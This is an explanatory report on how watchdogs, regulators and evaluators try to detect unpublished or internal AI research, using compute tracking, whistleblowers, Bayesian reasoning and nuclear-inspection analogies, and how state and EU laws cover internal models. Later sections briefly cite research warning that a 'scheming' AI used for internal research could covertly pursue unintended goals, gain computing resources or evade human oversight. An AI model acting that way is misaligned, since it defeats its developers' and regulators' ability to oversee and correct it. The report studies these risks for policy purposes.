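# Secret AI Research: What Watchdogs Cannot See and Whether Whistleblower Rewards Can Reveal It

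## What AI watchdogs do and what counts as secret research

An AI watchdog is any body that tracks the development of artificial intelligence to warn, inform or enforce rules. Governments run some, and charities and research groups run others. Very few have the right to inspect a laboratory. Most rely on what developers publish, release or declare, and on what developers cannot easily hide, such as a large data center.

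Secret AI research is research whose existence or results are hidden from a particular watchdog. The same research can be secret to one watchdog but not another. For example, a government office may have spent weeks testing a model that no newspaper has heard of. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since a company that keeps a training method from its competitors is usually acting within the law.

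### The main kinds of watchdog

Government AI institutes test models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release for dangerous abilities and weak points in their safeguards, and developers provide the models under voluntary agreements. In October 2026 the British AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. That access had looked less certain a month earlier, when Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing for the second time in a month. The institute wrote in a published letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

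The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that in November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore lost a source of information, whatever the centre's staff still know.

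Regulators are watchdogs that can impose fines or other penalties. The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, relies first of all on company declarations. A developer must notify it when a model passes a set amount of training computation. Sometimes a company's declaration is the only record. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of a training run from November to January. The blog Tech Trenches pointed out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic's own documents were the only source for both dates.

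Independent evaluators get closer to the work when companies invite them in. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative but had let METR state its main conclusions about risk. Auditors hired by the companies may soon do related work. On 3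 December the White House said that six firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Other groups track chips and data centres, which requires much less cooperation. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, built from satellite images, construction and air-quality permits, company statements and news. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses the chips, even at a site it has analysed well, because rental deals between AI companies and data-centre owners are frequently secret. The consultancy SemiAnalysis sells companies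 a similar model, also based partly on satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Incident databases collect cases in which AI systems have caused harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, launched in 2020. It depends on press coverage and reports from the public, so an incident can appear there only after someone outside the company learns of it.

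### Training compute and H100-equivalents

Regulators and data-centre trackers measure the size of AI work in different units, which are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is an amount, like the litres of water in a pool.

Lawmakers use training compute because developers can calculate it early and it gives some indication of how capable a model is likely to be. The AI Act's extra duties for models with "systemic risk" cover systems that took more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using this kind of threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve notification and closer testing, then choosing safety measures based on the test results.

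An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI sets it at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, the chip's theoretical peak for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training. To express a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each and divides the result by the H100's peak speed. A data centre with 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, therefore counts as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

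Multiplying a site's computing speed by its running time gives the total operations it can perform. Ten thousand H100s at full speed perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second and would reach the European threshold in just under six days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, and at a third of it the same chips would need about two and a half weeks. From a site's capacity, a tracker can work out the largest training run it could have hosted in a given period, but not whether the chips spent that period training a model or answering customers' questions.

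### The 2021 proposal to monitor AI from public data

The idea that governments should systematically follow AI research predates most of the bodies that now do so. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that facial recognition and faked video had caught governments off guard. They also wrote that officials still learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build their own permanent capacity to measure AI repeatedly.

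Officials would test products already on the market, following the model of a 2019 study in which NIST compared more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups than for others. To monitor research, officials would count publications by field and country and track scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests such as ImageNet for recognising images and SuperGLUE for language. They would also track the growth of training datasets and use papers to work out how much computation each result had taken. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, already did some of this counting. It found that computer vision made up 31.7% of the AI papers posted in 2020 on the main preprint server, where researchers share work before peer review.

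Whittlestone and Clark hoped that such data would also give early warning. Language models became more capable with more computation, so a government that knew where the largest computations were running would have some idea of who was about to produce a powerful system.

Nearly all of these inputs are things developers have chosen to publish or sell. Whittlestone and Clark wrote in a footnote that governments would analyse what was commercially available and would not seek privileged access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. They made an exception for national security, where they expected some monitoring to use classified data or confidential exchanges with industry. Outside that exception, a government running the 2021 system would learn very little about a laboratory that neither publishes nor sells its work.

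Clark's own company, Anthropic, has since described the gap in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which states that the world today cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. The company offers three figures from its internal records that a count of published papers would not reveal: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents on its systems, and how it divides its computing capacity. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

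### Unpublished results, internal models and undeclared projects

The simplest kind of secrecy is a known laboratory keeping results to itself. Anthropic openly trains models, for example, but outsiders have had to estimate how much training compute each one takes. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 FLOP and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). When a laboratory leaves compute figures out of its published papers, watchdogs can no longer use the 2021 method of collecting them from those papers, but anyone can still test the released models, and satellites still photograph the data centres.

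Companies have reasons for withholding results, some of which concern safety. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

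A developer can also keep a whole model in-house. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside its own organisation, whether or not it later releases the model publicly. METR's report mentions three such models at Anthropic, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Customers could not try these models, and public benchmark tables did not include them. The nonprofit CivAI notes in *AI models are outperforming expectations* that its chart of AI progress covers only public models and leaves out the best one a company might have internally. Satellite images are of little help, because a data centre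 looks the same from above whichever model it is running. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's own account, or that of an evaluator or institute it has let in. Some disclosure laws now require parts of the company's account.

An undeclared project is one whose existence, not just its results, is unknown to the watchdog. Current cases are therefore hard to cite, but some ways of hiding one are known. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes. Suppose a government installs smuggled chips at a military site and trains a model there. It publishes no papers and releases no model, and a regulator has no company to question. Satellite images could still help, but only if someone looks in the right place. Epoch AI found previously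 unknown Amazon and Microsoft data centres only because it was searching the same business park for one of Meta's. If a search finds nothing, there may be no project, or the project may not be visible.

A project can move from one of these conditions to another. For example, if a journalist reveals the military site, the project is no longer undeclared, but its results may stay unpublished for years.

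### Whistleblowers, leakers and spies

Any sizable project has people who know about it, including engineers, contractors and the staff who order equipment. A tip is information that one of them submits to an authority about a possible violation or danger. For an undeclared project, a tip may be the only source that identifies the project directly.

A whistleblower is someone, usually an insider, who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A leaker passes confidential information to people not authorised to have it, often journalists. The information need not concern wrongdoing, and could be the launch date of a new product. A spy gathers information covertly for a rival company or a foreign state. For example, an engineer might learn that her employer has trained a model above the legal threshold without telling the regulator. She is a whistleblower if she informs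 the regulator, a leaker if she posts the model's source code on a public forum, and a spy if she passes the code to a foreign intelligence service that has recruited her.

Real cases are often harder to classify. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had begun reporting informally to an office of the White House. They asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. They were leakers, because they disclosed internal government conversations to the press. Whether they were also whistleblowers depends on whether the arrangement is a danger worth reporting and whether a news agency counts as someone able to act. The story's other sources disagreed on the first point.

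### Protecting a whistleblower and paying one

A law can offer whistleblowers protection, a reward, or both. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making, for example by firing or demoting them. If the employer does so anyway, the usual remedy is to restore what the person lost, such as the job or the missing wages, so protection at best leaves whistleblowers about where they would have been had they kept quiet.

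A reward is a payment to a whistleblower for information. It may be a share of the money collected from the violator (a percentage reward) or a preset amount for qualifying information, regardless of any fine (a fixed bounty). If a regulator collects a $10 million fine and the law grants the whistleblower 20%, the whistleblower receives $2 million. If the regulator confirms the tip but collects nothing, a percentage reward pays nothing, while a fixed bounty of $500,000 would still be due.

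Rewards and protections can also help different people. A retired electrician who recognises an unlisted data centre from its cooling equipment gains little from a ban on dismissal because he has no job to lose, but he could still qualify for a bounty. A junior researcher whose report leads to a safety fix and no fine would get nothing from a scheme that pays a percentage of fines, but might badly need protection from dismissal.

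## How much to infer when a watchdog sees nothing

Until an insider comes forward, a watchdog can rely only on its own records, and for most companies and countries those records show no secret AI project. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the watchdog was to notice a project if one existed. Finding nothing is good evidence that there is no project if the watchdog inspects every large data centre in a country, but almost worthless if it only reads press releases.

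### Why a watchdog's records are a biased sample

A project enters the records only if it leaves a trace and the watchdog collects that kind of trace. Satellite images reveal projects that need large buildings, and counting papers, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed, reveals laboratories that publish. The recorded projects are therefore likely to be larger, more open about their work and less careful than the rest, which statisticians call selection bias. Deliberate hiding increases this bias because the people with the most to hide try hardest to leave no trace.

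Selection bias can also arise when nobody is doing anything wrong. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes a case from computer security. Researchers who find a way to attack an AI model can publish it, while a company that blocks the attack has little reason to explain how. Published research can therefore contain many attacks and few defences even if companies use good ones. The paper cites a survey whose authors knew of no industry defences against several methods of copying a model, but companies may have had defences they did not disclose.

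Contracts can also leave gaps in the record. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). If an evaluator does not report a problem, it may have found none or may have agreed not to write about it.

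### Bayes' rule applied to silence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the chance that a company has a secret project after a watchdog sees nothing there. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody knows the true ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have a secret project, so the chance for any one company is 10%. A watchdog that would notice 30% of such projects finds 30 and misses 70. It also sees nothing at the 900 companies that have no project. Of the 970 companies where it sees nothing, 70 have a secret project, so seeing nothing lowers the chance only from 10% to about 7.2%.

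If 100 of 1,000 companies have a secret project and the watchdog would notice 90% of those projects, it misses 10. It therefore sees nothing at 910 companies, and the chance that any one of them has a project is 10 in 910, or about 1.1%. In general, if *p* is the prior chance that a company has a project and *d* is the share of projects the watchdog would notice, the chance after it sees nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

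| Prior chance of a secret project | Watchdog would notice 30% | Watchdog would notice 60% | Watchdog would notice 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 28.6% | 9.1% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who initially thinks a secret project is 50% likely should still put the chance at 9.1% after a very good watchdog finds nothing.

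Searching again helps only if the second search could catch what the first one missed. A second, independent search with a 30% chance of finding an existing project would lower the 7.2% to about 5.2%. Going through the same satellite images again would leave it at 7.2%, since a project hidden under an ordinary warehouse roof would still be hidden. The formula also assumes that the watchdog never raises a false alarm. If it suspected 30% of innocent companies as well as 30% of guilty ones, its silence would carry no information and the chance would stay at 10%.

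Silence also changes which kind of secret project is most likely to exist. Suppose half of all secret projects are large and half are small, and the watchdog would notice 55% of the large ones and 5% of the small ones. It would still notice 30% overall, so the chance that a secret project exists after silence is again 7.2%. But about two-thirds of that chance now comes from small projects, so a watchdog that responds by buying more satellite images is looking for the wrong kind of project.

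### Why detected cases do not give the detection rate

The calculation depends on *d*, the share of projects the watchdog notices, which it cannot work out from its list of successes alone. A watchdog that has found six projects would have the same files whether there were six in total (*d* = 100%), 20 (*d* = 30%) or 60 (*d* = 10%).

Nuclear arms control has the same problem despite decades of inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. He found that the strongest widely used inspection system of each type had "zero known major failures" and had detected every known attempt at a serious violation. But at most a few attempts are known, and a system that catches only half of all violations would still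 catch three out of three one time in eight. The known attempts also exclude any violation that was never discovered.

A few past cases came to light independently of the watchdog. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons. It had made seven explosive devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023). Investigators can compare a confession like this with what outsiders knew at the time. But a government that confesses after giving up its weapons may not be typical of governments that keep theirs.

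Comparing two watchdogs' findings can also help estimate how many projects remain hidden. Suppose one has found 20 projects and another 15, with six on both lists. The second watchdog found six of the first one's 20, which suggests that it notices about 30% of all projects and that its 15 finds come from a total of about 50. Together they have found 29, so about 21 remain hidden. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate comes out too low if the watchdogs share sources, because they then find the same projects. It also leaves out any project that neither watchdog could have seen.

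Researchers can estimate coverage more directly for data centres. Epoch AI, for example, estimates 46%, but that is a share of all working AI computing capacity, most of which nobody is trying to hide.

### Correct and complete declarations: Iraq in 1991

Many watchdogs start from a declaration, in which a company or state lists what it has. A declaration is correct if everything on the list is true, and complete if nothing is missing. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed sites, but they have to look everywhere else to check completeness.

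The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. This includes verifying that states' declarations are both correct and complete. Before 1991, however, the agency concentrated on the material and sites that states had declared. Iraq was secretly working on a bomb while it had a safeguards agreement with the agency. The press had speculated about hidden activities for years, but "no hard information was available", according to an IAEA account of the inspections. National governments held the little that existed.

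After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to declare all its material usable in nuclear weapons and all related facilities. Iraq's first two declarations were deficient, as a speaker noted at an IAEA meeting later that year. Inspectors now had much wider powers and some filtered intelligence from governments. One of their first aims was to trace a suspected programme to enrich uranium in centrifuges. During the second inspection, Iraqi staff removed material after the chief inspector ordered that nothing be moved, and photographs strengthened the inspectors' suspicions. According to a 1991 IAEA report, the team concluded that Iraq had an undeclared programme using a different technique, which separates uranium atoms with powerful magnets.

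Iraq had also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel, with a deadline of April 1991. Air raids stopped that work in January. The fuel was under safeguards, and the IAEA judged that taking it would have been a "blatant and readily detectable violation". The old system therefore had a good chance of catching the theft of declared fuel but very little chance of finding an undeclared enrichment programme, so a clean inspection of the fuel was no evidence about whether such a programme existed.

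In response to the failure, the agency's governing bodies affirmed between 1991 and 1993 that existing agreements already gave it the right and the duty to check completeness, and states later negotiated the Additional Protocol. Under the protocol, states declare more sites and inspectors can investigate suspicious ones more easily. Even so, Baker notes that inspectors looking for undeclared sites depend partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies.

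The agency now words its findings according to what it could check. In 2006, it concluded only that *declared* nuclear material had remained in peaceful use for 78 states without an Additional Protocol in force, according to its annual statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute. If a state has a protocol in force and the agency also finds no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that the agency had done so for 72 countries as of the end of 2020.

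AI watchdogs could word their findings the same way. If a company reports the training compute of every model it has released but leaves out a larger one it uses internally, its declaration is correct but incomplete. A regulator that has checked only the reported figures should say that the declared models meet the rules, not that the company does.

Iraq later provided an example of the opposite mistake. By December 1998 the agency had no key nuclear disarmament issues left to settle there, but its remaining concerns included "the lack of evidence that Iraq had abandoned definitively its nuclear programme", according to another text reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Inspectors left that month, and for the next four years the agency only checked declared material once a year. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found that Iraq had not restarted the programme. Missing a project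 is a reason to lower the estimated detection rate, but it does not make every later lack of findings suspicious.

### Georgy Flyorov and the missing fission papers

Silence can also be evidence of a secret project, if it begins in a field where people used to publish. In the best-known case, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, searched foreign journals in 1942 for new work on nuclear fission. He found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start its own programme.

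He was right about the American papers. Physicists in the United States had agreed to withhold sensitive results, including the discovery of plutonium. *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, printed the plutonium papers only after the war, when its editor, John Tate, had to decide whether it was safe to publish them (APS News, 2024).

The inference worked because fission had been a busy public subject. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) could still base its argument that a chain reaction was possible on numerous recent papers, most of them from abroad. The field was small enough for one expert to follow, and Flyorov knew which results ought to have come next. Several groups also stopped publishing at about the same time, just when their subject had become more exciting, so loss of interest was a poor explanation.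 The war was a better explanation, since it had moved many physicists to other work such as radar.

Bayes' rule shows why these conditions mattered. Suppose, again for illustration, that Flyorov first put the chance of a secret Western bomb project at 10%, and that the journals would empty 80% of the time if there were such a project and 5% of the time if there were not. Finding them empty would then raise the chance to 64%.

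Flyorov could not tell from the journals how far anyone had got. In 1942 he saw only that papers were missing, both for the German project, which never came close to a bomb, and for the American one, which produced three by the summer of 1945. Stalin did not act on the letter alone. He started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 after prompting from his scientists and intelligence reports about the British and American work, according to an archive's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director.

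### Whether Flyorov's method works for AI

If one laboratory withheld a few hundred AI papers, the gap would not show up in overall paper counts, which are rising fast. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. AI tools that speed up research and writing are part of the reason. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap, but it still received about 42,000 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

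A watchdog could follow individual companies instead, but many have no publishing record, so it would have no drop in output to notice. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues looked for papers by all 317 AI companies that had been "unicorns", private firms worth more than $1 billion, between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. Together, the unicorns accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers, according to Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their results, so the companies disclose more than its figures suggest.

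*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that Google and Microsoft produced more papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, than any other institution in its sample. But Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has become more selective about what it publishes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that stricter vetting had made publication harder, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months. One researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers today. Google published the transformer, the design behind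 today's language models, in 2017. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*.

Both accounts can be true, and together they make it harder to infer a secret project from silence, as Flyorov did. A laboratory can hold back its few most important results while its total output looks normal. And if it does stop publishing on some topic, the most likely reason is competition. If the laboratory in the earlier example would go quiet for ordinary commercial reasons 60% of the time, rather than 5%, its silence would raise the chance of a secret project from 10% to only about 13%.

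Transparency scores are another way to look for change. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the computing power used in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several harder to meet. Only seven companies submitted reports about themselves, down from 14, and the researchers had to collect public information on six others.

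Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The index also has a selection bias. Wan and colleagues left out developers that had not released a foundation model in 2025, because they wanted to cover active ones. A company that spent the year training models only for its own use would therefore have been excluded instead of lowering the average. Such companies may become more common. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected AI companies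 to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected them to release such models. Some interviewees thought that leaks, boasting and the need for revenue would reveal these capabilities anyway.

Flyorov's method is still useful for narrower questions. A watchdog can note when a company stops reporting a figure it used to report, or when a productive research team stops publishing while its members stay in their jobs. It can then check whether competitors have done the same, which would point to a commercial trend. A change at only one company is more suspicious, and the watchdog at least knows which company to ask.

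## Checking known companies for unreleased models and internal use

A watchdog that knows which company to question still has to know which model to ask about. Even at well-known companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a model that only employees use may have no public name, price or test score. In November 2026 OpenAI voluntarily published a chart of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the chart shows a large improvement up to GPT-6.2, which customers can use, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model.

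Leaving out internal models can also make progress look slower than it is. METR concluded from its study of Anthropic that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Someone who saw only public models could have argued that the pace was unchanged apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the internal models ruled out that explanation.

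Outsiders sometimes learn of a non-public model from results it helped produce. In early November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. Its research system ran a non-public Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Outsiders thus learned that the model existed and could help with research-level mathematics. But a regulator cannot learn from a proof what safeguards the model has or what Anthropic's staff use it for.

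### Why the strongest models appear inside companies first

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues) argued that this would become normal, predicting that the most advanced systems would first exist inside the companies developing them. Its reasoning was mainly economic. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so a model that can do part of their job is worth a great deal to its developer. The company can use it to build the next model sooner, then use that model to go faster again, which lets the leading company pull further ahead. To protect its lead, the company may also release less, and some models might only ever be used internally.

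A model used internally can also behave differently from the version on sale, even if both come from the same underlying model. Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be allowed to change experimental code or start a training run on the company's servers, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. A watchdog that tests only the public version may therefore miss the riskiest uses.

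Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. First, a company could unknowingly assign AI research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system could gain access to more computing resources while it worked on its successors. Second, rapid, secret progress could give a company great economic or political power before governments notice.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little direct evidence about internal use. They had a few public statements, such as Google's report that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, but no evidence on whether companies checked internal models less carefully than public ones. OpenAI's chart and METR's study have since supported their prediction that the strongest models appear inside companies first. There is less evidence that companies are cutting back on releases. Anthropic alone recently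 published safety results for four new Claude models, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Stix and colleagues recommend several steps to companies, including testing for scheming before internal use, limiting which employees can use which models, and setting up a board and a team to supervise internal deployment. The most useful recommendation for watchdogs is that companies write a system card, a document describing a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, before using the model internally. Companies would share the card with selected staff and government agencies. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy and help with security in return.

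They also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. Whether a particular internal model is covered depends on the details of each law.

### Disclosure duties in the United States and Europe

No general US law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as CNA explained in September 2026. Existing rules cover particular consequences. For example, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that finds in testing that its model tries to escape human oversight may have no clear duty to tell the public.

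California, New York and the European Union have rules written for AI developers, and the White House has a voluntary review.

| Rule | Main trigger | Does internal use count? | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, in safety frameworks, quarterly summaries and incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
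| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Being a large developer with a model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Yes, in nearly the same way as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Placing a general-purpose model on the market; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Probably, once the developer builds the model into a system for its own use | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, for companies that signed the code |
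| US federal review | Planning to release one of the most powerful models | Not as publicly described | None published |

Under California's law, signed in September 2025, companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and government bodies check their claims. This approach gives *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, its title. The report says the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every quarter they must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of those risks. But the law treats a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so a model that stays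 in-house needs no public transparency report of its own. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CNA.

Kwon and Casper found that New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use. The act also adds a register, for which large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew the statement every two years. Once the law takes effect, the state's attorney general will be able to sue companies that break it, according to Mondaq.

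The European rules are less clear about internal models, and their boundaries remain untested. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, in effect since August 2025, begin when a developer places a model on the market, which seems to leave out a model that only employees use. But the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". One of its recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system in service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most internal models used for real work, since a company usually has to connect a model to tools and other software before staff can rely on it. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but they think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify.

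Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. Their most detailed reports, with test results and descriptions of a model's abilities, are due only when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore expect European regulators to receive mainly a high-level safety framework for models that stay inside the company.

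The US federal government asks developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. A model that a company does not plan to release would never reach that point. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the White House does not plan to publish the details of its framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it also covers internal use. A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy by arguing that the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but other watchdogs cannot treat the review as evidence that someone has examined a company's internal models.

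### Gaps in the rules on internal models

Kwon and Casper identified three weaknesses in these laws and in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026.

The most basic problem is unclear scope. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours they use it or how much the company relies on its work. If 20 engineers let a model write most of the code for the next training run, the company could argue that 20 users are too few to count as extensive use. The problem with the federal bill is its penalty. The bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request,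 but the penalty for refusing is a ban on deployment outside the company, which would not affect a developer that never planned to release the model.

Lawmakers cannot easily fix this with a more precise definition. An engineer who asks a model to debug its successor's training run is using the model for work and may also be testing it. Covering every experiment would burden ordinary research, but exempting all research would miss the use that most concerns Stix and colleagues.

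The laws also rely on assessments at fixed moments, while internal models can change every day. Customers want a product that behaves the same from one week to the next, but a company can keep retraining a model it uses internally, connect it to new tools or copy it into several specialised versions. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January and makes small changes throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable. The state laws let the company set its own criteria for which changes require a new disclosure, and it may decide that no single change was large enough. The company must still submit its next quarterly summary, but it need not include the underlying test data.

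The European code instead calls for a new assessment when the model changes, such as when it gains access to additional tools. This suits models that change continuously better, but the developer still judges whether a change has seriously undermined its earlier case that the model was safe.

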